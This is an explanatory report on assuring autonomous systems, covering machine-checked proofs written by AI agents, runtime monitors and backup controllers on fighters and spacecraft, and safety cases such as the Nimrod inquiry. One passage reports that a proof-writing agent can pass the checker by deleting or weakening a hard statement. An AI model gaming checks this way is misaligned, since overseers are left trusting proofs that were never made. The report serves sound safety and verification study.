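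| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | about 6,000 | about 32,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 proved | about 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | about 1.6 million | 102 days with AI agents |

The projects proved different things, so the comparison is rough. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did a great deal of work during the 102 days. They designed the overall approach and wrote instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. But they did not have to read 1.6 million lines of proof, because the checker verified them.

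Other projects went even faster. In four weeks, agents directed by one researcher wrote and proved *SafeJIT* (2026), a small engine that translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. Companies are also adopting the method. Lean (2026), which makes a widely used proof checker, quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic software: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

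The people who run the checker still have to know what it checked. Kan and colleagues warn that an agent free to edit the files can pass the check by deleting a difficult statement or replacing it with a weaker one, so their system also confirms that every original statement is still there. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues more generally that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but has not, by itself, changed the effort needed to trust them.

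Compilers and kernels are also easier to verify than a vehicle that plans its own route, because engineers can state fairly exactly what a compiler or kernel should do. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of model checking, since even a capable language model cannot shrink a system's state space.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof inherits any mistake in the specification, such as a missing rule against pointing a spacecraft's camera at the Sun.

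A specification can also require too little. The main theorem about xv6 states which outputs are allowed when a user types certain commands, but does not require any output. A kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system and saw it respond, so an ordinary test covered something the proof did not.

People can often review a short specification more easily than a long program, and Donaldson recommends testing specifications as well as reading them. This helps less with autonomous systems, which may have no specification to review. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of expert workshops, calls the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

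Some requirements for autonomous machines are easy to state as formulas. In the K9 experiment, one formula required the rover's second drive to start within ten seconds of the end of the first. The requirement "fire only at combatants" has no agreed formula. Under the laws of war, people may be lawful targets because they belong to an armed force or because they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target. These facts concern membership, conduct and intention, which a machine with a camera would have to infer from images.

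Engineers can prove a substitute property, for example that the weapon never fires outside a marked area, or never fires unless its classifier gives "combatant" a score above 0.99. The first proof is valuable if the weapon measures its own position correctly. The second doesn't show that the target is a combatant, because the classifier may give a farmer with a shovel a score of 0.995.

Armies rely on human soldiers, who have no formal definition of a combatant either. This is a fair objection to making proof a condition for all reliance. But proof is still unavailable for this requirement, so relying on the weapon's judgement would have to be justified in some other way.

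### Old doubts about program proofs

Program proofs had critics long before anyone applied them to autonomous weapons. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other and used the result, which exposes mistakes. Proofs about programs are long and dull, they argued, so nobody would read them and this checking would never happen.

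Proof checkers have largely answered the objection that proofs about software are too tedious for people to check reliably. A checker's accuracy does not decline over a long proof, and its own faults have a good chance of being found because it is small and many people use it for unrelated work. People still have to read and argue about the specification.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also objected that real programs keep changing, and that verifying a new version might be as hard as verifying the old one. "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification," they wrote, in a passage that Donaldson quotes. The year of work after one change to seL4 suggests they had a point. Donaldson now thinks the objection would be much weaker if AI could repair proofs largely automatically, and sees growing evidence that it can.

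The philosopher James Fetzer made a deeper objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof concerns a program as an abstract object, but people rely on a physical machine. Only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the mathematics assumes, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do.

Fetzer was right about this, but the same is true of calculations about bridges, and engineers still use those and test the assumptions behind them. A processor model is well suited to such tests because it is precise and thousands of programs depend on it. Even so, while verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in their formal model of the processor, which came from the international body responsible for the processor's design. It is reassuring that the proof exposed the error, but the model was already widely used.

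Small simplifications in a proof can also hide errors. A proof that treated a tenth of a second as exact would have missed the error in the Patriot's clock. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that some neural-network verifiers had a similar flaw because they ignored the computer's rounding of numbers. They constructed inputs that fooled networks these verifiers had certified as resistant to them.

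For an autonomous vehicle, the model also has to include mud, worn brakes, bystanders and perhaps an enemy. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model or the specification is wrong in an important way, a flawless proof cannot by itself make her more than 99% sure that the vehicle is safe. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, she would need to be extremely sure of the proof's assumptions, and the evidence for those comes from observation, which has all the difficulties of testing. The proof still narrows the testers' task, because they can concentrate on a list of assumptions.

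Proving each part of a system correct does not automatically prove the whole system correct. Two vehicles might each be proven to give way to the other at a crossing, and so wait there forever. Anjana Rajan wrote in a keynote abstract for seL4's 2026 summit that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system stays unpredictable.

For these reasons, engineers often prove only that a small monitor, which can override the complex software, meets its specification, and they treat the proof as one piece of evidence among several.

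### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. This would require three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of serious harm.

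This structure answers part of Fetzer's objection by making the model of the world explicit, so that others can criticise and test it. Where nobody knows what a bystander will do, the model can allow for every possibility, and the proof must then cover them all. But a sufficiently cautious model may leave the AI with nothing it can provably do safely. For example, a vehicle that must allow for any pedestrian to step out at any moment can hardly drive anywhere.

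Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main criticisms of this approach. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping someone design a dangerous virus, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model accurately enough for a proof. Even with a perfect model, the prover would need detailed measurements of the situation, which are rarely available. Dickson also argued that a proof about a physical device stays valid only while the device matches its description, so someone must keep inspecting it.

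Supporters can reply that AI may help build the models, just as it now helps write the proofs, but models are harder to check. A proof checker can immediately verify whether a proposed proof is correct, so language models are useful for writing proofs even though they are unreliable. There is no comparable checker for a model of how a virus spreads or how a crowd reacts to gunfire. People have to compare the model's predictions with what happens, which is slow and, for rare disasters, may be impossible.

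The proposal looks more promising where both the model and the specification are mostly about software. Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency that set out to develop the idea. Its 2026 call for proposals, which Donaldson describes, is for cybersecurity projects that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Donaldson's own project under the call aims to prove that software for running language models computes exactly what the model's mathematical definition requires. Such a proof would not show that the model's answers are good.

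## Limiting untested software while it runs

Engineers can limit the harm software does without proving anything about it. Suppose a new program sorts lists very fast but sometimes makes mistakes. A few lines of code can check whether each result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails the check or arrives too late, the computer uses a slower sorting program that engineers have proved correct, so the list always comes out sorted, whatever faults the new program has.

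Runtime assurance does something similar for machines. A complex controller normally chooses the machine's actions. A simpler monitor tracks its state, and a switching rule transfers control to a backup controller when the machine gets too close to a forbidden state. The backup may be able to do little more than brake to a halt, or level an aircraft's wings and climb.

The computer scientist Lui Sha described one such arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

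A vehicle can't undo a wrong turn the way a computer can throw away a badly sorted list and start again. The monitor therefore has to act before anything goes wrong, and the hard part is working out how early it must act.

### When to switch

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish two sets of states. The allowed set, A, contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine inside A from then on.

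More formally, let b(t, x) be the state the machine reaches t seconds after the backup takes over in state x. The state x belongs to S if b(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0. The switch to the backup must happen while the machine is still in S.

The monitor can enforce this by predicting the state that each command from the complex controller would lead to. If that state is in S, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over while the machine is still in S, so it can keep the machine there. S is therefore an invariant, like the evenness of the counter in the earlier proof, whatever complex controller is used, provided that the machine starts in S and the predictions are right.

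Engineers cannot simulate the backup forever, so they choose one that ends in a condition the machine can stay in. A car can stand still, an aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low, and a spacecraft can stay in an orbit clear of its neighbours. The monitor then only has to check the path to that condition.

A vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle at speed v, with braking deceleration a and a delay τ before the brakes take effect, needs a distance of vτ + v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s, with deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of half a second, it covers 10 metres during the delay and 50 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 60 metres from the obstacle. A vehicle 30 metres away at this speed is still in the allowed set but has already left the safe set.

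Small changes in the assumptions move this boundary a long way.

| Change from the example | Distance during the delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 15 | 112.5 | 127.5 |
| Braking of only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 10.25 | 55.1 | 65.4 |

A monitor that assumes a dry road will therefore act 50 metres too late on a slippery one. If the sensors can detect obstacles only within 80 metres, the vehicle in the example must never exceed about 23 m/s, even on an empty road, because an obstacle could appear at the edge of their range.

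Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. If they return it as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the machine is well clear of the danger. Another is to replace the switch with a filter that changes the command gradually, and only as much as safety requires. Many such filters solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, which takes computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex where computing power and time are short, and adds that gradual handovers are difficult to verify.

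### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which went into American F-16 fighters in autumn 2014, has the best-documented record. Its "complex controller" is the human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

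In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. These counts of saves are good evidence that the manoeuvre works, but they don't give a failure rate, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed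 to prevent.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and preventing collisions third. Interference could stop the system from preventing collisions at all, because pilots can turn it off, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out what counted as unnecessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive toward the ground and start the recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

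That leaves little room for error, but Auto GCAS can work within it because its task is unusually well defined. The ground doesn't move, a map shows where it is, and one manoeuvre avoids it in nearly every case.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights, fighting simulated opponents while staying within real airspace boundaries. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited much of the work's speed to the aircraft's safety trip system, which let engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours.

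DefenseScoop (2024), a defence news site, reports that the project had made 21 flights by September 2023. In the last of them, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft were about 1.1 seconds apart. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the agents off, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to.

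Twenty-one flights without a pilot takeover are encouraging but weak statistical evidence. They support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that pilots would have to take over on fewer than about 13% of such flights. Even this assumes that the software stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the course of those flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

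More demanding flights have followed. In February 2026, The Aviationist (2026) reported on trials of missile-evading software, again with pilots on board who could disengage it. According to Defence Industry Europe, the campaign covered more than 100 test points, and students at the school tried out algorithms for measuring how closely the flights matched the simulations. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights (DefenseScoop, *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*, 2026). A parallel programme tested stricter safety rules on another supplier's agent, but the Air Force's account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for the rules.

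None of these reports separates the effect of automatic limits from that of the safety pilots, or of agents that simply flew well. The clearest test of the limits themselves used a human pilot who was trying to break them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights of the X-62A in September 2024 with a filter called Guardrails. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. In every cycle the software works out the smallest safety margin, h, that the aircraft would have during that turn, and then mixes the two sets of commands:

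command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how quickly control passes between them.

The pilot pushed against a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a vertical boundary in the air over 14 test points, sometimes more than one at once. The aircraft never crossed them, but it exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because it responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The model also treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model, and say a wider margin or a better model would remove the overshoots.

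The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the filter did not intervene because no rule forbade it. A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has thought to write down, just as a proof covers only what is in the specification.

Guardrails has not yet flown with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter on a neural network flying a simulated X-62A. With suitable tuning, this filter also prevented violations.

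### Safe modes in spacecraft

Spacecraft had safe modes, a form of runtime assurance, long before that term existed. When a spacecraft detects an internal fault, it stops its planned activities and enters safe mode. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as preserving the craft's fundamental health while it requests recovery instructions from Earth. The backup has a modest task, mainly to keep the craft powered, at a tolerable temperature and in radio contact.

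This works well for a probe coasting between planets, because very little can happen to it while it waits. Near another spacecraft, the backup needs more care because switching off the engines could lead to a collision. One design in the 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues must keep a small spacecraft at least half a kilometre from another. Its backup steers the craft into an orbit that stays outside that distance with the thrusters off, so the craft can wait there for instructions without using fuel.

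### What the small component makes possible

The main advantage is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, which may be small enough to prove correct with the methods described earlier. They can update the complex controller, or make it more complicated, without repeating or adding to this verification, which is how the X-62A team could fly new agents within hours. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, every update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, but this does not matter for the limits that a sound monitor enforces.

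The complex controller still has to be reasonably good. Suppose it would leave the safe set once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent this one time in 10,000. The machine then breaks a limit once in ten million hours. If a worse controller would leave the safe set every hour, the machine breaks a limit once in 10,000 hours with the same monitor and backup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against using it where a simple controller would do the whole job, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

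Relying on tests for the one-in-10,000 figure is risky. A new version of the complex controller may bring the machine to its limits in different ways, such as at higher speeds or in unusual attitudes, and the monitor may then face situations that its tests never included. A proof that covers every state in the safe set avoids this problem.

Preventing harm also doesn't ensure that a system completes its task. A delivery vehicle that stops at every shadow is safe but useless. A probe that enters safe mode on the day of a brief fly-by may survive undamaged but lose the observations it travelled years to make. Evidence about mission success has to come from elsewhere, usually from tests. The two methods complement each other because testers can show that the vehicle usually arrives, while the monitor guards against catastrophes too rare to measure.

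### Nowhere safe to go

Everything so far assumes that the backup can bring the machine to a safe state. Auto GCAS does not activate during landings, which require flying toward the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision. An airliner can usually break off a landing and climb away, but a probe descending to the surface of Mars can't, and after a certain point its only safe state is a successful landing. The backup would then have to be a second landing system, which might be nearly as hard to verify as the first.

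In combat there may be no safe state. A vehicle that stops under fire becomes an easier target, and one that retreats may drive into an ambush. Engineers can still define a safe set by leaving the enemy out of the model, so that "safe" means only that the vehicle does not collide with anything. The monitor may then work exactly as proved and still stop the vehicle where it will be destroyed. An enemy who learns what triggers the backup can trigger it, perhaps by putting a few boxes in the road.

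Limits can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and cross the boundary of its permitted airspace, with no time to prevent both. One design that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the boundary. This is sensible if the boundary marks the edge of a test range, but much less so if a city or a hostile country lies on the other side.

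Even on ordinary roads, stopping can do harm that a rule against collisions doesn't prevent, such as blocking a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention dozens of incidents reported by the city of San Francisco in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency crews.

### When the monitor depends on learned perception

The 60-metre rule is easy to verify, but the monitor needs data on whether there is an obstacle and how far away it is. On a road, a neural network usually produces this data from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the network misses a pedestrian, the complex controller and the monitor may both treat the road as clear, even if the monitor's arithmetic is provably correct.

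A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows that perception can fail even when the sensors work. An Uber test car first detected a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The vehicle in the worked example would need only three seconds' warning, the time it takes to travel 60 metres at 20 m/s. But the Uber software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other", then vehicle, bicycle, unknown and bicycle again. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it therefore never determined where she was going. They consider Uber's method of combining sensor data particularly poor, but add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the better methods now in use.

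Some monitors rely on learned perception, and others don't. A monitor that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a block of airspace needs only the aircraft's position, which a conventional navigation system can supply. Auto GCAS and Guardrails also don't rely on learned perception. Their impressive flight results therefore come from the easier kind of problem and provide little evidence of how well a monitor would protect pedestrians.

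### Ways to depend less on learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby don't expect anyone to establish that a learned component is reliable enough for a critical task, so they propose arranging the rest of the system so that less depends on it. The most effective step may be to change the task. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise pedestrians and other traffic, so a conventional monitor can be enough.

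Where this is impossible, they recommend a last line of defence with conventional software and sensors, such as radar connected to emergency braking. Such a crude backup may brake hard for a cardboard box, and braking does not prevent every kind of accident. In American Automobile Association tests they cite, current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did not help against side collisions at intersections.

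To make these interventions rarer, they would add a middle layer, as nuclear power stations do. A power station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a very high standard. In a car, the middle layer could use its own learned perception, with different sensors or training data. Its task could also be easier than the main system's, because it would only have to detect that something is there and keep well away from it, without telling a cyclist from a pedestrian. It might change lanes early when approaching the cardboard box, so the emergency brakes would never come on.

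Two perception systems can still miss the same pedestrian because some scenes are hard for every system, just as some inputs are hard for separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely on the middle layer only to reduce how often the emergency backup has to act, a modest claim that testers can check.

Another proposal changes how perception works. Most systems identify the objects in each new image from scratch. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer software that keeps a running model of the surroundings, predicts what the sensors should detect next and treats a large error as a warning. Suppose a car ahead vanishes from the sensor data. Software that starts from scratch with each image may treat the road as clear. A predictive system would look for an explanation, such as a white truck that is hard to make out against the clouds, and could slow down in the meantime. The idea is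 promising, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to provide only weak assurance by itself.

Finally, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several emergency backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and hard braking may suit a traffic jam, while a motorway needs longer-range sensors and earlier, gentler changes of speed. Each backup would be easier to verify than one designed for every road. Another component would have to recognise the current conditions and choose the right backup, and it would need strong assurance too. They think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

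These measures are less effective for an armed vehicle, because a conventional backup cannot determine from radar or navigation data whether a person is a combatant.

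## Assurance cases: arguing from many kinds of evidence

Engineers might have a proof about a vehicle's monitor, a few million simulated missions and a week of braking trials. Each result supports some statement about the vehicle, but someone still has to explain why the results together justify letting it drive. An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the subject is safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it.

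### A short case for a rover

Suppose controllers on Earth, who currently plan every metre of a Mars rover's route, want to let it choose its own path across a valley. The top claim is that the rover will not tip over or get permanently stuck there. The engineers divide this into three narrower claims, each supported by one piece of evidence.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The rover's map shows every rock and slope that could tip it over | 400 drives in a test yard where surveyors had measured every rock, with none missed |
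| 2. The monitor rejects any path within 20 centimetres of a hazard on the map | A machine-checked proof |
| 3. The rover never strays more than 20 centimetres from its approved path | Position measurements on sandy slopes in the same yard |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these to the top claim. If the map shows every hazard, the monitor keeps the path clear of those hazards, and the rover stays close to the path, then the rover never reaches anything that could tip it over. An assumption is a claim that the case uses without supporting it. This case assumes that the light and soil in the yard are similar enough to those in the valley.

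A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. Here, one defeater is that flat ground can hide sand so soft that the wheels sink. The rover could get stuck even if all three sub-claims were true, so the argument fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim affected by a defeater, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the team has dealt with the defeater. This rule applies here even if the proof of the monitor is flawless.

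The engineers might refute the defeater by showing that the valley has no soft sand, though pictures from orbit may not be enough to establish this. They might change the rover so that it stops when its wheels turn much further than it travels. They would then add a fourth sub-claim that the rover can always back out after stopping, supported by trials in soft sand. If the remaining risk is small, they might accept it and record why. They could also narrow the top claim so that it covers only tipping over. That would repair the logic, but the claim would no longer cover getting stuck, which the controllers also wanted to know about.

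### Why one method is not enough

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, no single test method is sufficient, so it recommends assurance cases to organise evidence from several. The methods can also check each other. Testers run a large batch of simulations, choose the most informative cases and repeat them with real equipment. A mismatch usually means the simulation contains a mistake, so they correct it and run the batch again. If the results agree, the live trials also lend some support to the simulated cases that they did not repeat. How much support depends on how similar those cases are to the ones tested live, and engineers can argue this openly in an assurance case.

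An assurance case can also reveal gaps between teams' work. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts while security testers look for known software weaknesses. Both may approve the robot without either checking whether an enemy could cause a dangerous manoeuvre by placing a misleading pattern in front of its camera. Someone who has to argue for a single top claim about the whole robot is more likely to notice this gap.

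The guidebook warns that such cases take a lot of time and become intricate for complex systems, and that the overall confidence is hard to assess.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a stricter version of the method. It allows only a few kinds of argument step, and each step should normally be deductive, which means that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Any condition that a step depends on goes into a separate "side-claim". For the rover, the side-claim would have to be something like "only the rocks and slopes in sub-claim 1 can end the mission", and writing that down would probably have led someone to consider sand.

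Assurance 2.0 also separates what the engineers measured from what they conclude. For sub-claim 1, they measured no missed hazards in 400 drives but conclude that the rover's map shows every hazard in the valley, which is a much stronger claim. By the 3/r bound, 400 drives without a miss show with 95% confidence only that the rover misses a hazard on fewer than about 0.75% of drives. At a rate of 0.75%, the chance of at least one miss in 200 drives would be about 78%. Many of the misses might be harmless, but the engineers would have to argue for that too.

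To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest measures such as

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)].

The result is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether the system is fit or unfit. The rehearsed demonstration scores close to zero because 95% of fit systems and 90% of unfit ones would pass it.

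The most distinctive demand is that the team actively search for defeaters. It may write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unfit. The team must defeat every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

This standard is less definite than it seems, because people have to decide which possibilities are credible. For a machine in an unfamiliar place, somebody can always think of another odd condition, and the conditions nobody thinks of are most likely to cause trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that indefeasible confidence is not certainty. Searching for objections still helps, because any that go unanswered at least stay visible.

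Experts disagree about how much confidence a team should gain from answering an objection, or "defeater". Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, report that some think an answer only restores the confidence the case had before the objection, while others think it justifies more. The second view is reasonable if the team searched hard for objections, but it also rewards teams for raising easy ones. One proposed measure counts how many defeaters the team has resolved, so a team could list ten trivial ones, answer them all and report a score of ten out of ten. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording why the team included or dismissed each one, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

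### Combining confidence

Suppose assessors are 95% confident in each of the rover's three sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. If the assessors don't know how the doubts are related, they can add the three 5% doubts to get a total of at most 15%, so the chance that all three are true is at least 85%.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations but no longer do so for general use. In a large case, both give very low figures almost regardless of the argument. With a hundred sub-claims, each held with 99% confidence, multiplication gives an overall confidence of 37%, and adding the doubts gives a minimum confidence of zero.

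Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer when pieces of evidence share an assumption. Sub-claims 1 and 3 both depend on the yard resembling the valley. If a 5% doubt about that resemblance is the only real doubt about either claim, the two are true or false together. The chance that both are true is then 95%, but multiplication gives about 90%, which here makes the case look weaker than it is.

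The error is more dangerous when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose the engineers also test the mapping software in a simulator, and that the yard drives and the simulator each have a 5% chance of misleading them. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance that both will. But if the simulator uses photographs taken in the yard, unfamiliar light in the valley could invalidate both. If there is a 4% chance of that, the chance that both mislead the engineers is at least 4%, which is 16 times the multiplied figure. Running a million more simulations with the same photographs would not reduce that chance. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with separately written programs, which tended to fail on the same inputs.

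If the engineers know nothing about what the two sources share, the only safe figure is 5%, as if they had just one source. They can do better by stating the shared assumption as a claim and testing it directly. For example, while controllers still plan the rover's route themselves, they could have it photograph the valley and check the software on those pictures.

The new method in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report uses different calculations depending on why a claim has several sub-claims. Sub-claims might cover different circumstances, such as day and night, or support the same conclusion in different ways, which can raise confidence in it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) shows how to find the assumptions that matter most by varying the confidence in one assumption and recalculating the confidence in the top claim.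 In its example, more doubt about the assumption lowered the estimate for the top claim and made that estimate less certain.

Some experts think nobody should rely on such numbers yet. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of several methods. According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway had little success or got implausible results, and wanted further validation before anyone used the methods to help decide whether to field a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids the counterexamples, but they still put logic and the search for defeaters first.

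They also give one historical example in favor of numerical estimates and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which a number might have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers were seriously worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. The calculations are probably most useful for finding the weakest part of a case, since that doesn't require the final percentage to be accurate.

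### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had just refuelled in the air, and leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for it. The accident shows how an assurance case can fail, though it is not evidence about autonomous software, because the Nimrod was a conventional aircraft with a crew.

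*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, severely criticised the safety case. An extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these, hazard H73, was the risk of fire around the pipe. People had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

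Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, gave more detail in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire later started.

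The safety case listed the hazard but did not assess it. Under the rule that an unresolved defeater leaves the top claim unsupported, nobody could have accepted this case. But the rule works only if somebody reads the list of open hazards and is willing to refuse approval.

Haddon-Cave recalls that the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints that railway companies relied on outsiders to write their safety cases, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice.

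Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, involve front-line crews and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The forces kept the method, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, describes it as good practice. However, Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

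### Evidence on whether the method works

One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, and nobody has good figures. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that some industries that use safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes this claim as the one that drew most attention to her article. The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules and governments are more likely to demand safety cases from dangerous industries.

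Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the effectiveness of most other safety activities hasn't been measured either, because it is very hard to measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out safety cases, but it doesn't show that safety cases work.

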